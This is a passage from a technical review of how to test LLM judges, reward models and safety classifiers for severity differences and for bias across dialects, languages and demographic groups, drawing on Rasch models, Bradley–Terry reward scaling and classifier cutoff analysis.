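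A single severity value per model hides differences between items. When Sachdeva and Boudol added a term for each combination of LLM and item, 30 of the 90 terms were significant. Every LLM was more likely to label a comment hate speech than its overall severity would predict, and most were less likely to label one dehumanising, violent or genocidal. In one example, about 88% of both people and LLMs rated a comment about disabled people as violent, but 75% of people and 11% of LLMs rated it as genocidal.

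These differences aren't necessarily the LLMs' mistakes. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that the LLMs read the severe items more literally than the human raters do. The genocide item, for example, asks whether the comment calls for deliberately killing a large group of people. If so, some of the human ratings may be further from the written rubric than the LLMs' ratings are. For the overall hate speech item, Sachdeva and Boudol suspect that safety training leads LLMs to apply the label whenever negative language appears near the name of a targeted group.

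### Strictness by the group a comment targets

The test for differential rater functioning used the 5,990 comments, which target 14 identity groups. Of the 126 combinations of LLM and group, 82 had a significant term. Even at a significance level of 0.1, chance alone would produce only about 13.

All nine LLMs had a lower threshold for comments about Muslims, so they rated these comments as more hateful than the human scale and their own general severity would predict. Most also had a lower threshold for comments about Jewish people. The threshold was generally higher for comments about gay people, so an equally hateful comment would tend to get a milder rating. The more capable LLMs generally had a higher threshold for comments about Black people, while the less capable ones all had a lower threshold. Llama 3.3 70B and Grok 4.1 had the most significant terms.

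A company that replaced human moderators with one of these models would therefore change how much protection each group gets relative to the others. The count of 82 doesn't measure the size of that change, because some of the tests used thousands of ratings and could detect small effects. The tests also appear to treat the human scores as exact, although some comments had only four human raters, so the true count may be lower. The human raters are also an imperfect standard, since Sachdeva and Boudol cite earlier evidence that people rate comments differently when the target is a group they belong to. The LLMs' apparent leniency on comments about gay people could partly reflect human raters who were stricter about those comments.

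A change in the prompt can also shift severity. Sachdeva and Boudol reversed most of the questions, putting genocide first and sentiment near the end. Most models became more severe, but the change was significant only for the four least capable. Among those four, the odds of a more hateful rating fell by 24% for MiniMax M2.5 and by 46% for GPT-OSS 120B. The order may not be the only cause, because the reversed prompt also dropped an example from the dehumanisation question. A tester who used different prompts for two groups could mistake the resulting shift in severity for a difference between the groups.

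Asking each question in a separate prompt mattered less for most models, but MiniMax M2.5's severity fell from −0.40 to −1.03. The ranking of models by severity stayed similar, with a correlation of 0.854. The comments are mostly in English, and each model rated each comment once, so the results may not carry over to other languages or prompts.

### Twelve language models marking essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* applied the same model to student essays in August 2026, with its predictions and analysis rules fixed in advance. Twelve LLMs from four providers marked 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, and eleven of them also marked 1,400 English essays from four exam tasks. Each judge scored each essay it marked at least three times. The study cost about $460 in model fees.

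On the Brazilian exam's scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points above the human marks on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below. The difference is 219 points, or 44 points on each of the five criteria, which is more than one step on the marking scale. Yet the judges' correlations with the human marks were all between .47 and .56. A school choosing between judges with similar correlations could therefore get very different pass rates depending on which one it picked.

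Trained examiners differed far less in severity. On the English tasks, the two human raters' averages were within 1% of the score range of each other, while the LLMs' averages covered 15% to 33% of it. Comparing two people with 11 LLMs exaggerates the contrast, but the standard deviation of severity was still 8 to 15 times as large among the LLMs. *LLM Judges as Raters* makes more tentative claims about which judges are strictest. Rewording the rubric left the judges' ranking by strictness mostly unchanged in Portuguese but changed it considerably in English. On some tasks, severity also varied with the quality of the essay, so one number per judge can be too simple a measure.

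General-purpose LLMs may be unusual among automated scorers in this respect. The meta-analysis *Differences between human and AI scoring* (2026) found that purpose-built scoring systems scored close to human raters, while LLM scores differed from human scores by 1.14 standard deviations.

A new version of a model can rate essays noticeably differently. The table shows how average scores on the Brazilian essays changed between versions, and gives a 90% interval for the change in quadratic weighted kappa, a measure of agreement with the human marks that counts large disagreements more heavily.

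| Change of version | Change in average score | Change in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | +0.025 to +0.059 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | −0.128 to −0.090 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | −0.021 to −0.001 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | +0.122 to +0.172 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | −0.013 to +0.030 |

All five changes in score were larger than chance would explain. If a school marked one group's essays before the update to Sonnet 4.6 and another's after it, the second group would seem to have scored 133 points lower. The models ran on a hosting service, so some of each change may come from the service's software. The provider withdrew access to Sonnet 4 before it could mark the English essays.

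### Predictions that failed

*LLM Judges as Raters* found that agreement with human marks clearly changed in four of the five comparisons between versions. A drop in agreement can therefore be a sign of a new version's effects, though it doesn't show whether scores have risen or fallen. The paper had predicted that severity would change while agreement stayed the same, which would have made the change in severity hard to notice.

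Correcting for severity also didn't reliably change which judge agreed best with people. It reversed the order of 16 pairs of judges, but the largest reversal was 0.029 on the kappa scale, and chance alone could produce reversals of up to 0.107. The test was too conservative to rule out smaller effects. These results don't show that severity matters for choosing between judges, though it clearly matters for a pass mark.

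Two comparisons gave opposite results on whether LLMs or trained human raters show more halo, in which an overall impression affects the score on every criterion. The planned comparison suggested that LLMs show more, with a leftover correlation between criteria of .26 against .15, just enough to meet the threshold set in advance. But the LLMs had marked Brazilian essays and the people had marked English ones. When both scored the same English essays on the same criteria, the LLMs' median correlation was .19 on one task, compared with .36 and .47 for the two human raters, and .37 on the other, compared with .53 and .59. The study leaves the question unresolved, partly because these correlations depend heavily on how the analyst fits the statistical model. The same human raters had correlations of .00 to .26 when the model included only people.

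Repeating the scoring didn't make the judges accurate either, because averaging more ratings only gives a more precise estimate of the judge's own standard. One or two ratings per essay were enough for a reliability of .80, but on three of the four English tasks, even the best LLM's marks differed more from a human rater's than the other human rater's did.

### Does severity carry over from one exam to another?

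The study tested for differential functioning by comparing how strict each judge was on the Brazilian and English essays. It measured strictness on a common scale based on the spread of human marks. The change in strictness between the two sets ranged from −0.84 to +0.42 standard deviations, and 5 of the 11 judges met the study's criterion for differential functioning.

These results don't show that the judges treat Portuguese and English writers differently, because the exams also differed in their rubrics, topics, students and human markers. The judges marked some of the Brazilian essays again with a single overall score instead of five criteria, to isolate the rubric's effect. That change alone moved severity by −0.79 to +0.41 standard deviations, almost the same range as the change between exams. Comparisons between languages should therefore use rubrics with the same structure. Neither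 set of essays came with information about the students, so the study couldn't test whether any judge was stricter with some groups of students than with others.

### Correcting a judge's strictness

*LLM Judges as Raters* also tested several corrections that were not in its original plan. The simplest is to have people mark a sample of essays, calculate the average difference between the judge's scores and theirs, and adjust all the judge's scores by that amount. With no correction, the typical error on new essays was 191 points. Samples of 10, 30 and 100 essays reduced it to 167, 162 and 160. Also stretching or compressing the judge's scale reduced it to 154. A more flexible method, which matches the whole distribution of scores, reduced it only to 178.

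Most of the error was therefore disagreement about particular essays, which an average correction can't fix. With a pass mark of 600, 56% of all the essays would have passed on the human marks but failed with one judge, Nova Lite. Correcting it with 100 essays reduced this share to 10%, but it then passed another 16% of all the essays that the human marks would have failed, so it still got 26% of the decisions wrong.

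The same approach works better for changes between versions. Correcting each version against 100 human-marked essays removed almost all of the spurious 133-point drop. A school can detect such a change by having both versions mark the same essays. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five changes at least 86% of the time, but the 19-point change needed about 100. Marking each criterion in a separate call also reduced halo, lowering the median leftover correlation from .31 to .16 among the cheaper models.

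None of these remedies removes a difference in strictness between groups. If a judge scores group A's essays 100 points too low and group B's 150 points too low, adding 125 points to everyone's score leaves the 50-point bias unchanged. To estimate that bias, the tester would need human-marked essays from each group. With typical errors of 160 points, 100 essays per group would give an estimate with a standard error of about 23 points, so a 50-point bias would be only just detectable.

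### Essays by writers with different first languages

In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) trained an open-weight model, Gemma 3 27B, on 480 human-scored essays. The model then scored 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, an English exam, with 1,100 from each of 11 first-language groups. It placed 78% of the essays in the same band (low, medium or high) as the exam's own raters. But within every band, it gave higher scores to writers whose first language was European than to those whose first language was East Asian.

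This result may overstate the bias because the bands are wide. A medium essay could have a human score anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, and the public data don't include the exact scores. Human raters put 61% of the German speakers' essays in the high band but only 17% of the Japanese speakers'. The German speakers' medium essays were probably closer to the top of the medium band than the Japanese speakers' were, so even a fair judge would score them higher on average. Exact human scores would show how much of the gap remains after accounting for this difference.

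In *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's scoring bias depends on recognising the writer's background. They had GPT-4o guess the first-language background of American school students from their essays, then score the same essays in a separate session. When it gave a definite guess, it was right 75% to 87% of the time. Scoring bias was larger for writers whose background it had guessed correctly, and on some topics its scoring errors were larger for non-native speakers it had identified as such.

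Recognition may not be the cause, because the essays that are easiest to identify as non-native probably contain the most unusual grammar and vocabulary, which could make them harder to score anyway. Five of the six topics also had only 26 to 60 non-native writers. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-4's scoring bias did not vary significantly with gender or first language.

Telling the model about the student can also change the score. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (2025) reviews a study in which ChatGPT 3.5, now long outdated, gave the same piece of writing different scores depending on the student's stated race, social class and school.

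### Team conversations by gender and race

In *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, Hao, Cui and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort 8,479 chat messages into five categories, such as sharing information or acknowledging a partner. The messages came from teams of four working together to plan a fundraising event, choose an apartment or solve a letter-and-number puzzle. Two trained people sorted the same messages, and one of them was an expert whose choices served as the reference.

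Hao and colleagues proposed three checks:

- Does GPT-4o agree with the expert equally often for each group?
- Within each group, does it agree with the expert as well as the second person does?
- Does its agreement with the second person follow the same pattern across groups as the two people's agreement with each other?

For the first check, they used logistic regression, much as in a test for differential item functioning, and accounted for several messages coming from the same person and team. GPT-4o's agreement with the expert did not differ significantly by gender on any task, or by race overall. However, the gap between Black and White participants changed significantly between the puzzle and the negotiation over the fundraising event. In the negotiation, the odds that GPT-4o agreed with the expert were about two-thirds as high for Black participants' messages as for White participants'.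 The table shows Cohen's kappa for that task.

| Group | Two people | GPT-4o and the expert | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.488 | 0.605 | 1,795 |
| Black | 0.466 | 0.435 | 253 |
| Hispanic | 0.405 | 0.572 | 106 |
| Asian | 0.634 | 0.476 | 176 |

Hao and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o isn't biased against Black participants, since it agreed with the expert about as well as the second person did. They attribute the gap to GPT-4o doing unusually well on White participants' messages. This explanation fits the numbers, but GPT-4o's agreement with the expert still differed by 0.17 between Black and White participants' messages, while the two people's agreement differed by only 0.02. If these codes fed into a score for teamwork, Black participants' scores would contain more errors.

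For Asian participants, GPT-4o's agreement with the expert was significantly lower than the second human rater's, both in the negotiation and across all tasks. Hao and colleagues attribute this to the small sample of 32 participants. Small samples give unstable estimates, and the human raters' agreement with each other on these messages was unusually high. With so few participants, the data can neither confirm nor rule out a bias.

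The third check found no systematic differences between groups. *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using LLM* (2026), the later journal version, still concludes that GPT-4o was consistent across groups. The evidence for this is good for gender but weaker for race. All three checks measure only how often coders agree, so they can't show whether GPT-4o's errors would raise or lower a group's scores. Hao and colleagues say that consistent coding is necessary for fair scores but doesn't guarantee them.

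### English learners' answers in science

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring*, studied short answers to 21 questions from California's eighth-grade science test. To score the answers, they trained BERT, a small and much older language model, separately for each question. The training answers came from English learners only, other students only, an equal mix, or a mix in the students' real proportions. They then checked whether the gap between the two groups' average scores was the same with the AI as with human scorers.

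For questions with about 30,000 answers from English learners, the score gap between English learners and other students was about the same whether humans or the model did the scoring. On the 0-to-2 scale, the median gap was 0.539 with human scorers and between 0.521 and 0.549 with the four versions of the model. Guo and colleagues also report no distortion for questions with about 1,000 such answers, but that claim is weaker. There were only five of these questions, and with five pairs of values the test they used can't produce a p-value below 0.0625, so no distortion, however large, could have been significant at the 0.05 level.

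With about 200 answers from English learners, two versions did distort the gap. It was 0.49 with human scorers, 0.37 with the model trained on an equal mix, and 0.14 with the model trained only on English learners' answers. That last model was right just 54% of the time, and an inaccurate scorer can shrink a gap by failing to tell good answers from poor ones, so the smaller gap may not mean fairer scoring. The models trained on the natural mix or on other students' answers produced no significant distortion. In all of these comparisons, the researchers used human scores both to train the model and to test it, so they would not notice a bias in the human scoring.

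### Cases that are hard for people and for language models

A judge can be equally strict with two groups but score one of them less predictably. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of inconsistency in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*. They fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the human ratings in SummEval, the collection of news summaries, and to ratings of the same summaries by 17 small open-weight LLMs. For each summary and criterion, they then measured how far the ratings were, on average, from the Rasch model's predictions. They call this average distance residual hardness.

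People and LLMs agreed moderately on which summaries were good (correlation 0.37) but hardly at all on which ratings were hard (0.145). Restricting the comparison to the three expert raters and the seven largest LLMs raised the rank correlation for quality to 0.69, but the rank correlation for hardness was still only 0.09.

LLMs and people also had difficulty with different criteria. Cong and colleagues counted a rating as hard if its residual was above the median for that kind of rater. For consistency, meaning whether the source article supports the summary, 75% of the ratings were hard for LLMs and 51% for people. For coherence, the figures were 35% and 57%. The researchers suggest that LLMs find it difficult to check facts against a source, while people apply more varied standards to coherence.

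Part of this pattern may come from the statistical model, which gives each summary a single level of quality across all four criteria. A well-written summary that misstates the facts would have large residuals even if every rater agreed about it. The LLMs were also small, with at most 14 billion parameters, so a stronger judge might do poorly on different cases. Cong and colleagues compared kinds of rater, not groups of writers, but a tester could calculate the same residuals for each group of writers. Larger residuals for one group would mean that the judge's severity describes its ratings of that group less well, even if its average strictness is the same across groups.

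## Comparing reward model scores across dialects and users

Examiners and LLM judges use a stated scale, so a tester can ask whether a 4 means the same thing in two groups. Most reward models have no such scale. They learn from which of two answers to the same prompt people preferred, and these preferences don't determine how a reward of 4 on one prompt compares with a 4 on another.

### Why average rewards have no common zero

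The usual training method assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(A) − r(B)]))

Adding a constant c to the reward of every answer to that prompt leaves the difference unchanged, and therefore the probability:

[r(A) + c] − [r(B) + c] = r(A) − r(B)

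The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the rewards for each prompt's answers can be shifted by a different constant. Suppose two answers to a Swahili prompt have rewards of 3 and 2, so the model predicts that the first will win 73% of the time. If the model added 10 to the reward of every answer to a Swahili prompt, these rewards would be 13 and 12, and the prediction would still be 73%. The model would fit its training data equally well, but its average reward in Swahili would be 10 points higher. Similarly, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that if people only compare poems with poems and code with code, the training data give no basis for comparing a poem's reward with a program's.

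A tester can still compare groups on anything calculated within a prompt, such as which of two answers gets the higher reward, how often that choice matches people's choices, and how steeply rewards rise with quality. But a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement among annotators only by shrinking the gap between two rewards, as *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out. A shallower slope in one language may therefore mean that its annotators disagreed more.

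Average rewards on different prompts are not comparable without further information, and changing even one word makes a different prompt. Each prompt's rewards include a constant that acts like an intercept, and the training data can't determine it. These constants don't matter when a developer picks the best of several answers to one prompt. They do matter if the developer keeps every example with a reward above 5, because examples from some prompts will pass more easily than others.

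Absolute judgments can supply the missing information. Fang and colleagues add two labels to each answer, one for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and one for whether it exceeds a high threshold. Their model treats an answer's reward as normally distributed because people disagree about it. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84% of people put an answer above the first and 50% above the second. The answer's reward must then have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 1. Because the thresholds are the same for every prompt, rewards for different prompts also share the same zero point.

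But in their experiments, the labels came from other reward models or from LLM judges. A reward model trained on pairs would pass its own arbitrary constants on to the labels, and a biased LLM judge would pass on its bias. A comparison between groups would be valid only if people applied "good enough" in the same way to both, which is the usual requirement for an anchor.

### African American Language

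In *Rejected Dialects* (February 2025), Mire, Aysola and colleagues tested 17 reward models on paired texts in mainstream American English and African American Language (AAL), a variety with its own grammar and pronunciation. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard benchmark, each with a better and a worse answer, and used rules to translate the prompts and answers into AAL. A model was accurate if it gave the better answer the higher reward.

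Every model was less accurate in AAL, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The loss was statistically significant for 12 models. Accuracy depends only on comparisons within a prompt, so the scale problem can't explain the loss. One model correctly ranked a refusal above an answer that gave a PIN when the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but it reversed the ranking when the prompt was in AAL ("What my partner iPhone PIN?").

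The translations may explain part of the loss. One set of translation rules changes grammar, and another changes spelling to reflect pronunciation. AAL-speaking linguistics students had rated the spelling rules at 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. Some of the translated answers contain forms such as "inclusify" and "deh result", so a reward model might be reacting to garbled text as well as to dialect.

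Mire and colleagues also tested whether the models gave AAL answers lower rewards than the same answers in mainstream English. With the machine-translated texts, all 17 models did, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. The researchers also tested 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions. These were mostly tweets, scored with an empty prompt, which is far from how reward models are normally used. On these pairs, nine models significantly favoured AAL, six favoured mainstream English and two favoured neither.

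A third test held the prompt fixed and varied the dialect of the answer. Even when the prompt was in AAL, all 17 models gave higher rewards to the mainstream answer, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations. A chatbot trained with these rewards would learn to reply to AAL speakers in mainstream English. Prompt constants don't affect this comparison, but it still relies on the translations. It also isn't obvious that replying in mainstream English is a fault, since Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAL speakers found a chatbot that used AAL less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English.

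*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) shows how easily prompt constants enter a comparison. Yang gave ten reward models the same reasoning problems in standard and African American English, with the same correct answer to both versions, and subtracted one reward from the other. The gap was significant for eight models, but its direction depended on the task. On average, rewards were 0.43 higher with the standard version for algorithm problems and 0.14 higher with the dialect version for planning problems. No task's effect exceeded 0.25 standard deviations.

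The two versions of a problem are different prompts, so the gap between their rewards includes the difference between their constants. That gap could be large without changing the ranking of any two answers, so it is weak evidence of bias. If the constants are arbitrary, they could also explain why the gap changes direction. A better test would score a correct and an incorrect answer to each version, then check whether the difference between the two scores is smaller in the dialect. Random typos would be a useful control for unusual spelling. Yang used this control when testing language models on the problems, and found that the dialect lowered their accuracy by 3.1 points, while typos and translations lowered it by at most 1.2.

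### Physicists, economists and other groups with different prompts

Different groups ask different questions in practice, so Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, wanted a fairness test that didn't require identical prompts. They used papers from arXiv, an online research repository, and treated eight fields, including physics and economics, as occupational groups. For each of 2,000 papers per field, the prompt asked for an abstract for the paper's title, and the response was the real abstract. They reasoned that experts had written all the abstracts, so a fair reward model should give every field the same average score.

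For each of the eight reward models, average scores for expert abstracts differed significantly in at least 23 of the 28 pairs of fields. Song and colleagues call this unfairness, but both the prompts and the responses differ between fields. A gap between physics and economics could come from arbitrary constants that the model adds to all scores for a given prompt, from real differences in how well the abstracts answer the prompts, or from bias. The study cannot separate these explanations because it assumes that expert abstracts are equally good instead of measuring their quality.

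Across fields, the average rewards of Nvidia's Nemotron reward model correlated above 0.8 with those of five of the other seven models. Purely random constants would not produce correlations this high. However, models with similar training data could have similar constants, and all of the models could be responding to a feature such as the length of abstracts in each field.

Song and colleagues also conclude that better reward models are fairer, because the two that ranked highest on a general benchmark, Nemotron and ArmoRM, had the smallest gaps relative to their average reward. That measure depends on where zero falls on each model's reward scale. A gap of 1 is 10% of an average of 10, but subtracting 9 from every reward would make it 100% without changing any preference. One model's gap was −112% because its average was negative. Nemotron and ArmoRM were trained on fixed-scale ratings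 rather than pairwise comparisons, so their zero is less arbitrary. This difference may explain their small percentages better than fairness does. On the study's other measure, which compares the gaps between fields with the variation within them, Nemotron was the second worst.

When users' prompts differ, comparing a reward model's rankings with the users' own choices is a sounder way to compare groups. In *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) used conversations from about 1,500 people around the world who had rated several answers to each of their own prompts. For each group, they calculated how often a reward model ranked two answers in the same order as the user. Across nine reward models, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest agreement was 0.8 to 5.6 percentage points for gender, 2.7 to 8.1 for location and 7.8 to 16.1 for religion.

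Prompt constants can't affect these figures, but the number and size of the groups can. Even if groups differ only by chance, the largest gap between ten religious groups will usually exceed the largest between three gender groups, and small groups make it larger. The significance tests also appear to treat every pair of answers as independent, although each user contributed many. Some groups may have had to choose between more similar answers, which would lower agreement even without bias. Matching pairs on how far apart the user rated the two answers would help to separate this effect from bias.

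### The same answer for different users

Scoring the same answer for every user seems to solve the problem of unequal answer quality. In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (January 2026), Harry, Ngong and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 127 questions about opinions and personal dilemmas without any information about the user. Three reward models then scored each answer seven times, once with no user description and once with each of six psychological profiles. The table shows how much two of the profiles changed the scores, in standard deviations.

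| Reward model | Distressed, vulnerable user | Driven, assertive user |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | +0.76 | +0.31 |
| DeBERTa | −1.08 | −1.11 |
| Skywork | −1.12 | −1.02 |

The evidence doesn't support Harry and colleagues' conclusion that a chatbot trained with ArmoRM would learn to prioritise vulnerable users, while one trained with Skywork would learn to neglect them. The user's profile is part of the prompt, so every comparison in the table is between different prompts. With DeBERTa and Skywork, the profiles of two very different users lowered the scores by almost the same amount, which suggests that much of the effect comes from having any profile at all. A uniform drop would not change which answer to a distressed user gets the highest reward.

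Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, separated the harmless part of such a shift from the part that affects training. They took prompts that differed only in the user's or subject's race or gender, sampled answers to both versions, and scored each answer under both prompts with a newer Skywork model. They kept only answers that mentioned neither race nor gender.

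Identical answers scored 0.243 points higher on average when the prompt contained "white" rather than "black". The shift was 0.331 for answers originally written for the white version and 0.153 for those written for the black version. If the shift consists of a constant and a bonus for matching the prompt, then constant + bonus = 0.331 and constant − bonus = 0.153, so the constant is about 0.24 and the bonus about 0.09. For gender, the constant favouring men was also about 0.24, and the bonus was 0.15.

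The constant has no effect on GRPO, a common training method that samples several answers to one prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. The bonus does affect it, because the reward model then ranks answers differently depending on the race or gender in the prompt, so training will teach the chatbot to answer the two versions of the prompt differently.

Another approach avoids prompt constants by putting the identity in the answer. In *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, Kumar, He and colleagues (2025) added "I am a woman" to the start of one copy of an answer and "I am a man" to the start of another, under the same prompt. A reward model they had trained on legal advice from Reddit scored the woman's copy higher about 90% of the time. That figure shows how consistent the preference is, not how strong, because even a tiny difference in score can decide between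 otherwise identical texts. To measure strength, they added "I am a woman" to only the worse of two answers, and the model's accuracy fell by 18 points from 79%. The models are old and people don't normally begin legal advice this way, but the test is easy to repeat on a current reward model.

For images, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that the race and gender of the people depicted predict reward models' scores.

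### When the score should depend on the user

Harry and colleagues argue that a chatbot should adapt its answers to the user but that a reward model should score a given answer the same for everyone. They compare the chatbot to a teacher, who should adapt to each student but shouldn't be marked down for having anxious ones. The analogy works for some constructs, such as factual accuracy, where the user's anxiety is irrelevant.

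Comparing scores for the same answer across users works less well for helpfulness, because the answer can deserve different scores. A brisk list of next steps may help a confident user and overwhelm a panicking one. GPT-4o wrote the study's answers without knowing who would read them, so a reward model that gave them lower scores for not fitting the user's profile could be correct. Training with a reward model that ignored the user also couldn't produce the adaptation that Harry and colleagues want. Before calling any difference a bias, the tester therefore has to decide whether the construct is the answer's general quality or its value to a particular user.

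Suppose the construct is helpfulness to the user. The tester could write a reassuring answer and a brisk one, score both for an anxious and a confident user, and calculate:

[r(anxious, reassuring) − r(anxious, brisk)] − [r(confident, reassuring) − r(confident, brisk)]

Each bracket uses scores from only one prompt, so the constants cancel. A positive result means that the reward model favours reassurance more for anxious users than for confident users. To tell whether this is appropriate tailoring or a stereotype, the tester needs to make the same comparison using the choices of real anxious and confident users. If the construct is accuracy, the result should be zero.

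Demir and colleagues made this decision separately for each of 2,582 pairs of prompts, using a language model to assign labels under a policy written with domain experts. The model labelled 1,737 pairs "invariant", because the answer shouldn't depend on race or gender, as with cooking instructions. It labelled 379 "dependent", such as requests for notable male or female filmmakers, and 466 "agnostic", meaning that either approach was acceptable, as with advice before a blind date. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that the labels reflect contestable moral judgments, and they decided not to release their scoring rubrics as a standard for others.

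### Training towards equal treatment

One remedy is to retrain the reward model. Li and colleagues had GPT-4o answer controversial questions from the perspective of different groups, then trained two reward models to give those answers more equal rewards. The average gap in agreement with real users fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for one model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the other. But both models became worse at scoring responses. The second model's accuracy fell from 84.9% to 73.9% on difficult chat comparisons and from 92.7% to 87.5% on safety.

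The method will probably cause some loss, since a reward model that scored every answer the same would perfectly satisfy the fairness goal. It also assumes that the groups' answers deserve equal rewards, but GPT-4o's impression of a religious group may be a poor answer for reasons unrelated to the group.

In October 2026, Demir and colleagues instead left the reward model as it was and changed how the chatbot learns from it. They aimed for counterfactual invariance, meaning that the substance and tone of an answer stay the same when an irrelevant detail about the person changes. They first trained a small language model on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people, then applied GRPO to the invariant pairs, either in its standard form or with one of four additions.

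| Addition to training | How it works | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Response Matching | Penalises different word-by-word predictions under the two prompts | Short demographic phrases still appear, and the answers drift apart |
| Reward Symmetrization | Averages an answer's rewards under the two prompts | Rewards of 10 and 2 still beat 5 and 5 |
| Reward Expectation Matching | Equalises the average rewards for the two prompts | The prompts' constants distort the comparison |
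| Transformed Reward Expectation Matching | Compares both sets of answers under the same prompt, after swapping words such as "he" and "she" | Some unnecessary disclaimers remain |

Ordinary GRPO made the chatbot more helpful but less even-handed. It produced the largest racial and gender gaps on yes/no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan, and the lowest ratings for treating people alike in open-ended answers. All four additions produced smaller gaps and a similar level of general helpfulness, as measured by the reward model. The last one, which removes the prompt constants, received the highest ratings for its open-ended answers.

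Response Matching did well on yes/no decisions but much worse on open-ended answers. When asked how to reach a savings goal, a chatbot trained this way told a white user to claim an employer's pension contributions and consult a financial adviser, but referred a Black user to workshops run by Black-led institutions and churches. A test that recorded only a choice between fixed options would not have detected this difference.

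The additions slowed the growth of bias during training, but none stopped it. Even with the best one, the reward model scored answers written for the group named in the prompt 0.41 to 0.97 points higher, whereas before GRPO there was almost no difference. When training also included prompts where race or gender mattered, the gap on yes/no decisions ended as large as with ordinary GRPO. The model trained with the best method also answered fewer questions correctly when the right answer required treating groups differently.

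Three LLM judges rated the open-ended answers. They gave identical scores on the invariant pairs 81% of the time, but their average kappa was only 0.26, partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but would not remove a bias that the judges share. A tester would need to check these judges for invariance too, ideally against ratings from people in the groups concerned.

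## Testing safety classifiers across languages and groups

A safety classifier compares every text with the same cutoff, whereas only the differences between scores matter when a reward model ranks answers to one prompt. A platform may remove a post that scores just above the cutoff and keep one that scores just below it, so a small bias near the cutoff can do more damage than a large one elsewhere.

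### How a score and a cutoff make a label

*Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* (Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts, 2008) studies selection by exam with the straight-line model from factor analysis, which also suits classifiers. Here the trait is harmfulness, the slope is the loading, and the classifier flags a post if its score is above the cutoff. In the example below, a trait level of 0 separates harmless from harmful posts. The intercept and the cutoff are both 0.5, the slope is 0.2, and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. A harmless post at −1 has an expected score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, two standard deviations below the cutoff, so the classifier flags 2.3% of such posts. It misses the same percentage of harmful posts at +1. The table shows how these false positive and false negative rates change if one number is different for one group.

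| Change for one group | Harmless posts flagged | Harmful posts missed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Intercept 0.1 higher | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Intercept 0.1 lower | 0.1% | 15.9% |
| Cutoff 0.1 lower | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| Slope halved | 15.9% | 15.9% |

Changing the intercept reduces one kind of error and increases the other, exactly as changing the cutoff does, so a separate cutoff for the group would undo it. Halving the slope increases both kinds of error, and no cutoff can fix both. Raising the cutoff to 0.6 would bring false positives back down to 2.3%, but the classifier would then miss half of the harmful posts.

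### Equal treatment and equal error rates

Fairness audits often compare false positive rates, meaning the share of each group's harmless posts that the classifier flags. But these rates can differ even if the classifier treats equally harmful posts alike. Imagine that it flags 5% of clearly harmless posts and 30% of borderline but harmless ones, whoever wrote them. Borderline posts make up 10% of harmless posts in group A and 40% in group B, perhaps because people in group B often discuss the abuse they receive. The false positive rates are then:

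Group A: 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 30% = 7.5%

Group B: 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%

A developer could equalise the rates by flagging only 2.5% of group B's clearly harmless posts and 15% of its borderline ones. Both groups would then have a false positive rate of 7.5%, but a borderline post from group A would be twice as likely to be flagged as one from group B. An audit that compared only overall rates would pass this adjusted classifier and fail the original, even though only the original treats matched posts alike.

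Borsboom and colleagues prove that this conflict is general. They define selection invariance as equal accuracy in every group on four measures. For a classifier, these are the share of harmful posts it flags, the share of harmless posts it leaves unflagged, the share of flagged posts that are harmful, and the share of unflagged posts that are harmless. If a test has measurement invariance and the groups differ only in their average trait level, all four measures differ between the groups. In the group whose posts are more harmful on average, the classifier flags a larger share of the harmful posts, and its flags are more often right. In the other group, it leaves a larger share of the harmless posts unflagged, and the unflagged posts are more often harmless.

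The reason is that most errors happen near the cutoff. In one example, the test rejects 16% of suitable candidates who are slightly above the required ability and 2% of those well above it, regardless of group. It therefore rejects 13% of suitable candidates in a group where 80% of them are only slightly above, but 5% in a group where 20% are. In simulations with group averages one standard deviation apart, the share of suitable candidates accepted differed by 5 to 10 percentage points. The share of accepted candidates who were suitable differed by up to 20 points when the test was less reliable.

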